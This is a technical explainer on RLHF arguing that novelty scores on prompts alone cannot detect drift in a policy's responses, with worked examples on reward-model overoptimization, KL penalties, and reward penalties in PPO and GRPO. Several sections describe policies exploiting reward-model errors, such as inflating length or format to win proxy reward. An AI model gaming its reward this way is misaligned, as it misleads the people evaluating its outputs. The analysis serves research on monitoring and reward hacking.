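# Why novelty scores on prompts miss policy drift during RLHF

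## What RLHF optimizes and what a novelty score measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. It suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or the right tone. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write responses that the second model scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides the work into learning what to achieve from the user's feedback and learning how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one stage in a longer sequence that developers now call post-training.

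The reward model only approximates human preferences, and it does so best on text that resembles its training data. As the language model changes, it may start to write text on which the approximation fails. A novelty score measures how unfamiliar an input is compared with a stock of known examples. Whether it can warn of this failure depends on which text it scores.

### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. Many later recipes adapt its method. Training starts from a pretrained model that can do little more than continue a text. In supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The resulting model is the reference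 policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the action is a whole response, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y, and π0(y|x) is the same probability before reinforcement learning begins.

The second stage builds the reward model. Developers sample two or more responses to each prompt, and labelers mark which they prefer. OpenAI did this for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model r(x,y) has to turn these choices into one number per response, and the standard route is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

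P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another is 0.5 when their rewards are equal, 0.73 when its reward is one point higher, and 0.88 when its reward is two points higher. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the preferred response to prompt x and y_l is the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves it unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. A reward of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

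The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer removed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the network turns the prompt and response together into a vector φ(x,y), called an embedding, and a last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of its entries, r(x,y) = η·φ(x,y). In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this embedding has 4,096 entries. Novelty scores also use embeddings, measuring the distances between them.

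Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimization, which limits the size of each update, and about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0), with x drawn from P(x) and y from π(y|x)

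P(x) is the distribution of prompts. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, which makes plain what the optimizer is after. For each prompt separately, the best policy takes the reference probabilities and reweights them:

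π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how the reward model's mistakes affect the policy. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reward model scores one response a point higher than another. The optimum multiplies the odds in favour of that response by e², about 7.4, whether the extra point reflects better quality or an error. Gaining reward from such errors is usually called exploitation.

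Best-of-n sampling applies similar pressure without any training. It draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest scorer. The pressure grows with n, and the formula log n − (n−1)/n converts n to KL divergence, so best-of-1,000 corresponds to about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms).

### What the reward model trains on and what it scores

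Each example in the reward model's training set consists of a prompt and two responses from an earlier model. For InstructGPT, most of those responses came from supervised policies and some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep repeating reward model training and reinforcement learning, using new comparisons from the best current policy. But human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so in the basic recipe developers train the reward model once and keep it fixed.

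During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new responses to the same kind of prompts it was trained on. The prompts in the two stages are closely matched but need not be identical. OpenAI's reward-model prompts included some written by labelers, while its reinforcement-learning prompts all came from API users, and Lambert points out that OpenAI did not document whether any prompts were used in both stages. The responses, however, are meant to change. Policy drift is the change in π(y|x) away from π0(y|x), and it can be good or bad.

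Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this mismatch out as an equation. They ask how much weight each old comparison should carry if the reward model is to suit the current policy and no longer the reference policy. The answer is the probability of the comparison under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. In that fraction P(x) appears above and below the line and cancels, as does the labeler's choice. What remains is

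[π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)] / [π0(y_w|x) · π0(y_l|x)]

which contains nothing but response probabilities.

Collecting more comparisons of the reference policy's responses does not remove the problem. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model converges to the best fit on those responses. If no setting of its parameters matches human preferences exactly, which is the normal case, that fit will generally differ from the best fit on the responses the policy writes now.

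### Overoptimization and the gold reward

Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. The score is commonly called the "proxy reward" because it stands in for that quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses "overoptimization" only for cases where more proxy reward means less true reward, while Ackermann and colleagues also count stagnation.

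Measuring the effect directly would take too many human judgements, because they would be needed at every step of a training run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scored response as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and measured the gold reward of the results without human labeling. Gold reward first rose and later declined.

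Aouad and colleagues use the same design with current models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses from a fixed reference policy and paired them off, which gives up to 300,000 comparisons. For the test, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts so they could measure best-of-n up to n = 8,192.

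The gold model is convenient but has limitations. Gao and colleagues concede that the set-up leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want, for instance when an answer merely looks right. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so results may not carry over to human judges. When the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake, the experiment doesn't count it and so understates the proxy's errors. Still, the design can show when a given proxy stops being a good guide, which is nearly impossible to determine otherwise.

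Gao and colleagues give an example of why it stops. Suppose longer answers are always better within the reward model's training data. The model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, even though they stop being better at some length beyond the data. They report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

### Novelty scores

A novelty score, or out-of-distribution score, measures how unfamiliar an example is, which should be useful if reward models fail on unfamiliar material. Computing it requires a reference set of examples that count as familiar, usually the reward model's training data, and an encoder that turns each example into an embedding. The score of a new example is its distance from the reference set, or how low the density of reference examples is around it.

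The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice. Let μ be the mean of the reference embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how far the embeddings spread in each direction and which entries vary together. For a new embedding z,

d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each direction in units of its own spread. If two independent directions have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a point 10 units from the mean along the first has an unremarkable distance of 1, while a point 10 units away along the second has a distance of 10. If the reference embeddings follow a multivariate normal distribution, their log density at z is a constant minus d(z)²/2, so ranking points from nearest to farthest is the same as ranking them from highest density to lowest. A 4,096-entry embedding needs more than 4,096 reference examples before Σ has an inverse. With fewer, practitioners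 have to shrink or simplify Σ.

The formula treats the reference set as a single cluster. If the set contains cooking questions and programming questions, their embeddings form two clusters, and a strange input midway between them gets a low novelty score because it is near the overall mean. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance from z to its k-th closest reference embedding, where k is often small. This distance is large for any input that is far from all the reference examples. However, the method requires storing the reference embeddings and searching them for every new input.

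Researchers usually grade novelty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen shifted example above a randomly chosen reference example. If three reference examples score 1, 2 and 4, and two shifted ones score 3 and 5, the shifted example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC measures how well a score detects a shift that the researcher defined in advance. It does not measure whether the reward model errs on the shifted examples, so a score can have a high AUROC and still be useless for predicting those errors.

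Novelty serves as a stand-in for the reward model's uncertainty partly because it takes less labeling and compute than the alternatives. Finding the reward model's errors directly takes new labels. Training an ensemble of reward models and measuring where they disagree multiplies the compute for training and scoring by the number of models. A novelty score on φ(x,y) reuses an embedding that the reward model already computes and adds a little arithmetic.

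There is also a piece of statistics behind it. Hold the embedding fixed, so that only the weights η in r = η·φ come from data. Fitting them to comparisons is then a logistic regression on the difference vectors Δ = φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l), as Liu and colleagues note. Standard theory gives the approximate variance of the estimated reward gap between two responses whose embeddings differ by δ:

variance ≈ δᵀ H⁻¹ δ, where H is the sum of p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ over the training pairs

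Here p is the predicted preference probability for each pair. The expression is large when δ points in a direction in which the training pairs rarely differed, so a response that differs from the others in an untested way gets an uncertain reward. The squared Mahalanobis distance has the same form, with the covariance of the embeddings in place of H and the offset from the mean in place of δ.

The connection is loose because the derivation assumes that only the last layer is trained, and developers normally train the whole network. The variance also covers only the uncertainty that comes from having few comparisons. It leaves out the error that Ackermann and colleagues describe, which persists even with unlimited data because the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, so a reward model can have low variance and still be wrong.

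The encoder's input is a separate choice. Encoding the prompt alone gives a prompt-only score, u(x). Encoding the prompt and response together and comparing the result with one pooled reference set gives a joint score, u(x,y). Both are called novelty or out-of-distribution detection, and people can easily cite a good AUROC for one as evidence that the other works.

### One prompt, two responses

Lambert uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to show how training changes format. An early language model answers it in a sentence. The richer answer has a title, a numbered list of steps for tonight and bullet points for daily habits.

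Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a policy answers a question about how to sleep better in 80 words of plain prose, advising the user to keep regular hours, avoid caffeine late in the day, and make the bedroom dark and quiet. Thousands of updates later, it answers the same question in 250 words under three headings, with bullet points, a sympathetic opening line, and a suggestion to see a doctor if the trouble persists. The reward model scores the second answer well above the first.

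The second answer may deserve its higher reward, since it contains more advice and is easier to scan. Or the reward model may have learned that length and headings went with quality in the reference policy's responses, and may be applying that pattern where it no longer holds. A human reader or a gold model could help settle which explanation is right. The question is the same for both answers, so a novelty score computed from its seven words cannot distinguish them.

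## Why a score on the prompt alone cannot see a change in the responses

The sleep question illustrates a general result. If training changes only the answers, a score computed on the prompts stays the same. The proof takes three lines, but its premises don't hold in some real training runs.

### Prompt shift and response shift

The probability that the reward model has to score a given pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of that response to it:

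P(x,y) = P(x) · π(y|x)

The mix of prompt-response pairs that the reward model has to score changes when either the prompt distribution P(x) or the policy π(y|x) changes. A prompt shift is a change in P(x), as when users start to ask about tax law. A response shift is a change in π(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) use these two names in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* and test each shift separately. For prompt shift, they train a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and test it on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they keep the prompts of the UltraFeedback preference dataset and have LLaMA3-8B write new responses. They list policy updates during training as one cause of response shift.

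KL divergence measures how much each factor contributes. Write P0 and π0 for the prompts and policy at the start of training, and P and π for those at some later step. The log-ratio of the two joint probabilities is log P(x)/P0(x) plus log π(y|x)/π0(y|x). Averaging it over pairs from the later step gives

KL(P·π ‖ P0·π0) = KL(P ‖ P0) + E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x))], with x drawn from P

In the basic recipe, the trainer samples prompts from one fixed pool, so P equals P0 and the first term is zero. All of the change is therefore in the second term, the divergence between the two policies' responses, averaged over prompts. P(x) cancels for the same reason in the weights that Ackermann and colleagues derive.

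The remaining term is the quantity that β multiplies in the RLHF objective, so the KL penalty is proportional to the whole shift in the reward model's input distribution since the start of training. If the policy answers half of its prompts exactly as before and has moved by 10 nats on the other half, the distribution of prompt-response pairs has moved by 5 nats. This divergence is finite for any pair of language models because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, a softmax output layer gives every possible response a probability above zero.

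*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) proposes a remedy based on the same split. It treats the old preference data as a source domain and the current policy's responses as a target domain, and it keeps adapting the reward model from the source to the target during training.

### The proof

Let u be any function of the prompt, such as a Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour distance or the output of a large neural network.

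1. The trainer draws x from P before the policy writes anything, so x has the same distribution whether π0 or π answers it.
2. Since u(x) depends on x alone, u(x) also has the same distribution under both policies.
3. The AUROC for telling new pairs from old ones therefore compares two independent draws from one distribution. With ties counting half, it is exactly 0.5 by symmetry.

The argument does not depend on the size of the drift, so a policy that has moved by 1 nat and one that has moved by 1,000 nats both give 0.5. A better encoder, a larger reference set, or a classifier that combines twenty prompt-only scores would not help, because the result would still depend only on the prompt x.

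If an experimenter samples 1,000 prompts for the old policy and a separate 1,000 for the new one, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.013, so a measured value of 0.52 could easily be sampling noise. If both policies answer the same 1,000 prompts, the two lists of scores are identical and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A prompt-only score may still be useful, because a reward model may well do worse on rare kinds of question, and the score could then rank prompts by expected error. But that ranking is the same at step 0 as at step 10,000, by which time the policy may have found responses that the reward model scores wrongly and that the reference policy never produced.

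A flat score also doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions with known answers, so the reward can be checked on all 25,600 responses in a run. The responses grew longer, but the reward did not rise with length, and the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat. Even as the policy's answers changed, the reward separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.956. A prompt-only score would have been just as flat in that run as in one where the reward model had failed completely.

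### A worked example with length

In an example with 1,000 fixed prompts, response lengths average 120 tokens under the reference policy and 200 tokens after training. We assume both distributions are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 40 tokens.

Now use length itself as the score. The difference between a random new length and a random old one has mean 80 and standard deviation √(40² + 40²) ≈ 56.6. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

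AUROC = Φ(80 / 56.6) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A cut-off at 160 tokens would flag 84% of the new responses and 16% of the old ones. Any prompt-only score stays at 0.50, and the same formula shows how the two scores part as the drift grows:

| Mean length after training (tokens) | AUROC of response length | AUROC of any prompt-only score |
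|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 140 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 180 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 240 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

At a mean of 200, the KL divergence between the two length distributions is 80²/(2 · 40²) = 2 nats. Length is only one feature of a response, so the full divergence between the policies is at least 2 nats.

A score can only detect changes in the features it takes as input, so a score based on response length also misses some changes. If the policy swaps cautious wording for confident wording without changing the number of tokens, the distribution of lengths stays the same and the length score stays at 0.5.

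*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a measured case of similar size. In one run on Spider, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, the mean response grew from about 30 to 67 tokens, while every other Spider run stayed between 21 and 41. The policy had begun to wrap its queries in prose. The evaluator accepts only a bare query or a single block of code, so 1,030 of the 1,034 test responses had the wrong format and the run scored 0.0%. The judge failed to penalize the new format, but its reward fell slightly during the drift, so the policy was not exploiting the judge. This is one outlying run with a model as judge, but it shows how much responses can change on familiar questions.

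The same work also compares responses to identical prompts at different times, since each training prompt appears once per epoch. The mean reward rose from the first visit to the second in all twelve runs that rewarded responses for being indistinguishable from a reference. Correctness rose in ten of those runs and fell in two, with the larger drop, 3.9 points, in a run on school mathematics problems. Any prompt-only score with a fixed encoder gives each prompt the same value on both visits.

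*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) makes another direct comparison, using an English summarization dataset with the responses, the prompts or both translated into French, Spanish and German. Its novelty score, −log(e^r1 + e^r2), uses the two rewards that the model gives to a pair of responses, so it depends on the responses as well as the prompt. With English prompts and translated responses, the score reached an AUROC of 0.73. A prompt-only score would get 0.5 there, since the prompts are the same. Translating only the prompts gave 0.63, and translating both gave 0.77. Translation is a cruder change than policy drift, and 0.73 is a modest score for detecting a change of language, but the experiment isolates the effect of changing the responses.

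### The same problem in anomaly detection

Statisticians studied this problem long before RLHF. *Anomaly Detection: A Survey* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines a contextual anomaly as a data point that is anomalous in a specific context but not otherwise. It divides each data point's features into contextual attributes, which fix the setting, and behavioral attributes, which describe what happened in it. For example, a temperature of 35°F may be normal for a place in winter but anomalous there in summer.

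In RLHF the prompt is the contextual attribute and the response is the behavioral one. A 250-word answer under three headings is normal for a request to compare mortgage types but odd for a question about the capital of France. A prompt-only score is like a fraud detector that uses the date of each purchase but not the amount. It would not flag an unusually large purchase in July, because the date is ordinary.

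Hong and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data*, distinguish ordinary outliers, which are pairs with low P(x,y), from conditional outliers, which have low P(y|x) = P(x,y)/P(x). Their example is a search for wrong labels in a collection of images. Suppose that 20% of the images show beaches and 1% of those carry a particular wrong label, for a joint probability of 0.002. Suppose also that 0.1% of the images show glass-blowing and 90% of those carry the usual label, for a joint probability of 0.0009. A detector based on P(x,y) ranks the correctly labelled glass-blowing image as more unusual than the mislabelled beach image.

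A detector based on P(x) is even worse for this purpose, because a beach image's score doesn't depend on its label. *Out of Context* (2026), which covers anomaly detection on combined types of data, criticizes current systems for a related problem. Many of them compare new data with one fixed reference distribution that ignores context, which makes it hard to tell abnormal behavior from a change of setting.

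### The same problem in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log of past decisions, without letting it act and see the results. Each entry records a state s, the action a that some earlier behavior policy took there, a reward and the next state s′. Many methods learn a Q-function, Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard training target:

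target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. Every s′ comes from the log, but the maximum runs over all actions, including ones that nobody in the log took at s′.

Suppose the log shows a robot turning left or right at a junction, and Q correctly values the two moves at 1 and 2. The log never shows the robot reversing there, and Q values reversing at 9 when its true value is −5. Reversing therefore has the highest estimated value, and with γ = 0.9, the target for the previous step includes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The junction is one of the most common states in the log, so a novelty detector on states would not flag it.

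*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, notes that a shift in states does not affect training, because training never evaluates the Q-function at a state outside the log. A shift in actions does affect it, and the tutorial counts this among the largest obstacles to using methods that train a Q-function offline. If the policy can produce unfamiliar actions that the Q-function overrates, it will learn to produce them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same observation and attributes the failure to actions with "erroneously high Q-values".

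In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated running robot on a fixed log of expert behavior. The Q-values were enormous, but the returns the robot earned were negative, and adding more expert data did not close the gap. In RLHF terms, the proxy reward was very high while the true reward was poor. One remedy they discuss is to forbid any action whose probability under the behavior policy falls below a threshold, which is a test on the action given the state.

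RLHF has the same problem, with prompts as states, responses as actions, π0 as the behavior policy and the reward model as the Q-function. In both settings, the optimizer searches over outputs at familiar inputs and settles on outputs that the learned value function overrates. The settings differ in how errors spread. A Q-function's targets contain its own estimates, so an error at one state spreads to the states before it, whereas a fixed reward model does not train on its own outputs. Many RLHF methods also treat each prompt as an independent problem with no next state, a simplification that Liu and colleagues describe as a contextual bandit. Errors therefore don't compound this way in RLHF, but the responses still shift.

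### Where the premises fail

The proof assumes that the policy has no influence on which prompts it receives, that the pool of prompts stays the same, and that the score is a fixed function of the prompt. Real training runs can violate each assumption.

In a multi-turn conversation, the prompt for the second answer contains the first answer. If the policy wrote that first answer during training, the prompt reflects the policy's drift. If users choose their follow-up questions in the same way as before, given the conversation so far, the KL divergence between old and new second-turn prompts equals the divergence between old and new first answers. For example, if the first answers have moved by 10 nats, so have the second-turn prompts. A prompt-only score can then rise above 0.5, but it still doesn't measure any change in the newest answer.

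The same thing happens in offline reinforcement learning at deployment, when the policy's own actions lead it to states that are not in the log. The tutorial shows that if the policy stays within ε nats of the behavior policy at every state, the distribution of states it visits diverges from the behavior policy's by at most a constant times ε/(1−γ)². The factor 1/(1−γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9, and the tutorial calls the bound very loose in practice. The exception applies only when the policy writes the earlier turns. If developers train on stored conversations in which another model wrote the assistant's earlier replies, the prompts are fixed and the proof holds.

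Developers can add prompts or change their mix during a run. Suppose 10% of the prompts in the pool concern programming and the developers raise the share to 30%. A score that perfectly identifies programming prompts would then separate the new pool from the old with an AUROC of 0.6, even if the policy had not changed. The rise above 0.5 comes from the KL(P ‖ P0) term, and the score correctly detects prompt shift.

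The policy can also change the prompt pool indirectly. A trainer may retire prompts that the policy already answers well, or discard responses that hit the length limit. As the policy writes longer answers, prompts that invite long answers drop out more often, and the mix of remaining prompts changes. The score then moves because of drift, but only through a rule that acts on the responses. Scoring every prompt the trainer draws, before any filtering, removes this effect.

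**Changing encoders.** Some methods take embeddings from the policy itself. Training changes the policy's weights, so the embedding of an unchanged prompt moves, and u(x) is no longer a fixed function. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's hidden states to the reward model and fetch them again for the same text in every training round to keep them current.

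The effect on a novelty score depends on how the developer handles the reference set. If the developer computed its mean and covariance at the start of training, the current prompts will appear to move away from them. If the developer encodes the reference prompts again with the current policy, both sets move together and much of the apparent novelty may disappear. In either case, the score measures a change in the network's internal representation, not in its answers. Training could rotate the embeddings and adjust the output layer to match without changing any response probability. A frozen encoder avoids this problem.

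The response can also leak into a score meant to use only the prompt. This can happen with a bidirectional encoder, such as the DeBERTa model that LeVine and colleagues use as their reward model, because the state at each position can depend on every token. If a developer passes in the prompt and response together and averages the states at the prompt's positions, the average depends on both. In a language model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt cannot depend on the response.

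The reinforcement-learning prompts may come from a different source than the preference data. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues train the reward model on UltraFeedback and use prompts from a separate collection in the later rounds of policy training. A prompt-only score with the preference data as its reference set could then be high from the start, which might look like a sign that the policy has drifted.

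The proof still holds here because the comparison is different. Suppose the score ranks a reinforcement-learning prompt above a preference-data prompt 80% of the time. The AUROC against the preference data is 0.80 at step 0, before the policy has changed, and still 0.80 at step 10,000. The AUROC between step 0 and step 10,000 is 0.50. Developers can tell a mismatch that existed before training from a change during training by recording the score before the first update.

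### What a prompt-only score is good for

A prompt-only score is useful for finding prompts that are unlike the preference data, because the reward model may not have been trained on relevant comparisons for them. If developers trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and now want to optimize a policy on news articles, a score on the articles can flag the mismatch before the policy writes any summaries. They can then collect comparisons for the unfamiliar articles or leave them out.

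A novelty score on the prompt alone takes little compute. With a fixed pool and a frozen encoder, developers need to compute it only once per prompt, and recomputing it during training adds no information. Scoring becomes useful again when new prompts arrive, either in a later round of training or from users after release.

To monitor a run on fixed prompts, developers need measurements that can change when the responses do. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of reward scores, disagreement among verifiers, and responses that earn unusually high reward but do poorly on independent checks.

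## What a prompt-only score does as a penalty, a weight or a filter

Developers can also feed a novelty score back into training, so that the policy earns less reward where the reward model is on unfamiliar ground. The simplest way is to subtract it:

r̃(x,y) = r(x,y) − λu(x)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u depends only on the prompt, the penalty lowers the reward for every response to a given prompt by the same amount, so the optimal policy doesn't change. The average reward falls by λ·E[u(x)], but the policy can't reduce this drop by changing its responses, because the trainer samples the prompts.

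### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reward model scores at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.2. The prompt's novelty score is 0.8 and the penalty weight λ is 1, so the penalty lowers the rewards to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4. Best-of-n sampling picks C with or without the penalty. If the sample contains only A and B, best-of-n picks B either way.

The penalty also leaves the optimum of the KL-regularized objective unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that they have the same optimal policy. The penalty multiplies each response's weight, π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), by exp(−λu(x)/β). The normalizer is the sum of those weights, so it is multiplied by the same factor and the probabilities stay the same.

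This example uses β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues use for summarization, and a reference policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the penalty, the weights are 3.69, 6.03 and 16.29, which sum to 26.01. With the penalty, they are 0.75, 1.22 and 3.29, which sum to 5.25. The optimal probabilities are 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63 in both cases.

Training only approaches this optimum, by following an estimated gradient. For one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is the sum over responses of r(x,y)·∇π(y|x). The penalty adds

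−λu(x) · Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = −λu(x) · ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = −λu(x) · ∇1 = 0

because u(x) is the same for every term and the probabilities always sum to one. Reinforcement learning uses this fact on purpose. Trainers subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the action, from every reward to make the gradient estimate less noisy, and a prompt-only penalty is one more baseline. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, show that with the average reward as the baseline, the gradient depends only on reward differences between two responses to the same prompt. The difference between C and A is 1.2 under either reward.

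This result holds on average, but single updates can differ. If the trainer samples A and uses no other baseline, the size of the update is proportional to 1.0 without the penalty and 0.2 with it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes even that difference. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than expected. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula:

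advantage of response i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a group of A, B and C, the mean is 1.57, the standard deviation is 0.49, and the advantages are −1.15, −0.14 and 1.29. The penalty lowers the mean to 0.77 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.49, so the advantages don't change. *CoRPO* (2025) describes the group mean as an estimate of the prompt's true expected reward from a finite number of samples. The penalty cancels even if that estimate is poor, because it shifts the rewards and their mean by the same amount.

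### Weights, filters and labels

Multiplying the reward by a weight w(x) does change the policy. The objective for one prompt becomes

w(x) · E[r(x,y)] − β · KL = w(x) · ( E[r(x,y)] − (β/w(x)) · KL )

The factor outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best for that prompt, so the weight has the same effect as changing the KL coefficient from β to β/w(x). With a weight of 0.5, the example's β of 0.5 becomes 1.

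| Reward that the policy optimizes | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| r(x,y) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| r(x,y) − 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 · r(x,y) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A lower weight keeps the policy closer to the reference on prompts that look unlike the preference data, which may be a sensible precaution. But it limits good and bad changes alike. If C's score of 2.2 is an error, C's probability still doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 at half the weight.

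In GRPO, even a per-prompt weight on the reward has almost no effect. It scales the numerator of the advantage and the standard deviation equally, so it cancels except for the small contribution of ε. A developer who wants per-prompt weights has to apply them after normalization.

Giving a prompt a weight of zero removes its reward but keeps the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its reference answers on that prompt. Dropping the prompt removes both. Because the same network answers every prompt, habits it learns elsewhere, such as longer answers or more headings, can carry over to the dropped prompt without a KL penalty there to counter them.

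Developers can also send high-scoring prompts to human labelers. Training the reward model on the new comparisons changes r(x,y) itself and may reverse the order of B and C. That information comes from the labelers, though, and the score doesn't help developers choose which responses to compare.

### Where the cancellation fails in practice

Real training code adds steps that the algebra leaves out. Wu and colleagues list reward normalization, scaling and clipping among the known sources of instability in PPO (proximal policy optimization). Each can let a prompt-only penalty affect the policy update.

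Many trainers divide rewards by their standard deviation across a batch or over the run so far. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the penalties vary independently with the same standard deviation, the combined standard deviation is √2. Dividing by it multiplies every reward by 0.71, which is equivalent to raising the KL coefficient β by 41% on all prompts, familiar and unfamiliar. If high novelty scores tend to fall on prompts with high rewards, the penalty can reduce the spread and weaken the KL constraint.

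If the trainer clips rewards, the penalty can push the policy harder towards a response on a prompt where it was meant to make training more cautious. With rewards capped at 2.0 and no penalty, C's reward falls from 2.2 to 2.0 and its lead over B is 0.5. With the penalty, C's reward is 1.4, the cap no longer applies, and the lead is 0.7.

PPO also has to learn its baseline. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, many systems attach a small value head to the policy network and train it to predict the return, including the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates for two equivalent reward functions, because the value head has to learn the prompt-only difference between them. If the head already predicts the average unpenalized reward, 1.39 in the example, adding the penalty lowers the advantages of A, B and C from −0.39, 0.11 and 0.81 to −1.19, −0.69 and 0.01.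 Until the head learns to predict the penalty, PPO lowers the probability of almost every response it samples. These errors would average out in an exact gradient, but PPO uses finite samples and clips its updates, so some of the effect can remain.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, uses only reward differences, so such offsets don't affect it. GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much damage the offsets do.

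Discounting can also make the penalty slightly favour longer answers on unfamiliar prompts. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) notes that in most language-model training the reward arrives only at the last token. If the trainer uses a discount factor just below 1, a penalty given there counts for less at the first token the longer the response is. With a factor of 0.999, the example's penalty of 0.8 is worth 0.71 at the first token of a 120-token response and 0.66 at the first token of a 200-token response. Without discounting, this effect disappears.

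Conversations in which the policy writes the earlier turns are an exception here too. Suppose two possible first answers lead to histories with novelty scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and the later rewards are otherwise equal. If the trainer credits the whole conversation's reward to every turn, the answer that leads to the more familiar history gains 0.5 in reward over the other. At β = 0.5, this multiplies its odds against the other answer by e, about 2.7. The penalty is still the same for any two second answers to the same history. If the trainer treats each turn as a separate problem, the penalty is the same for both first answers as well.

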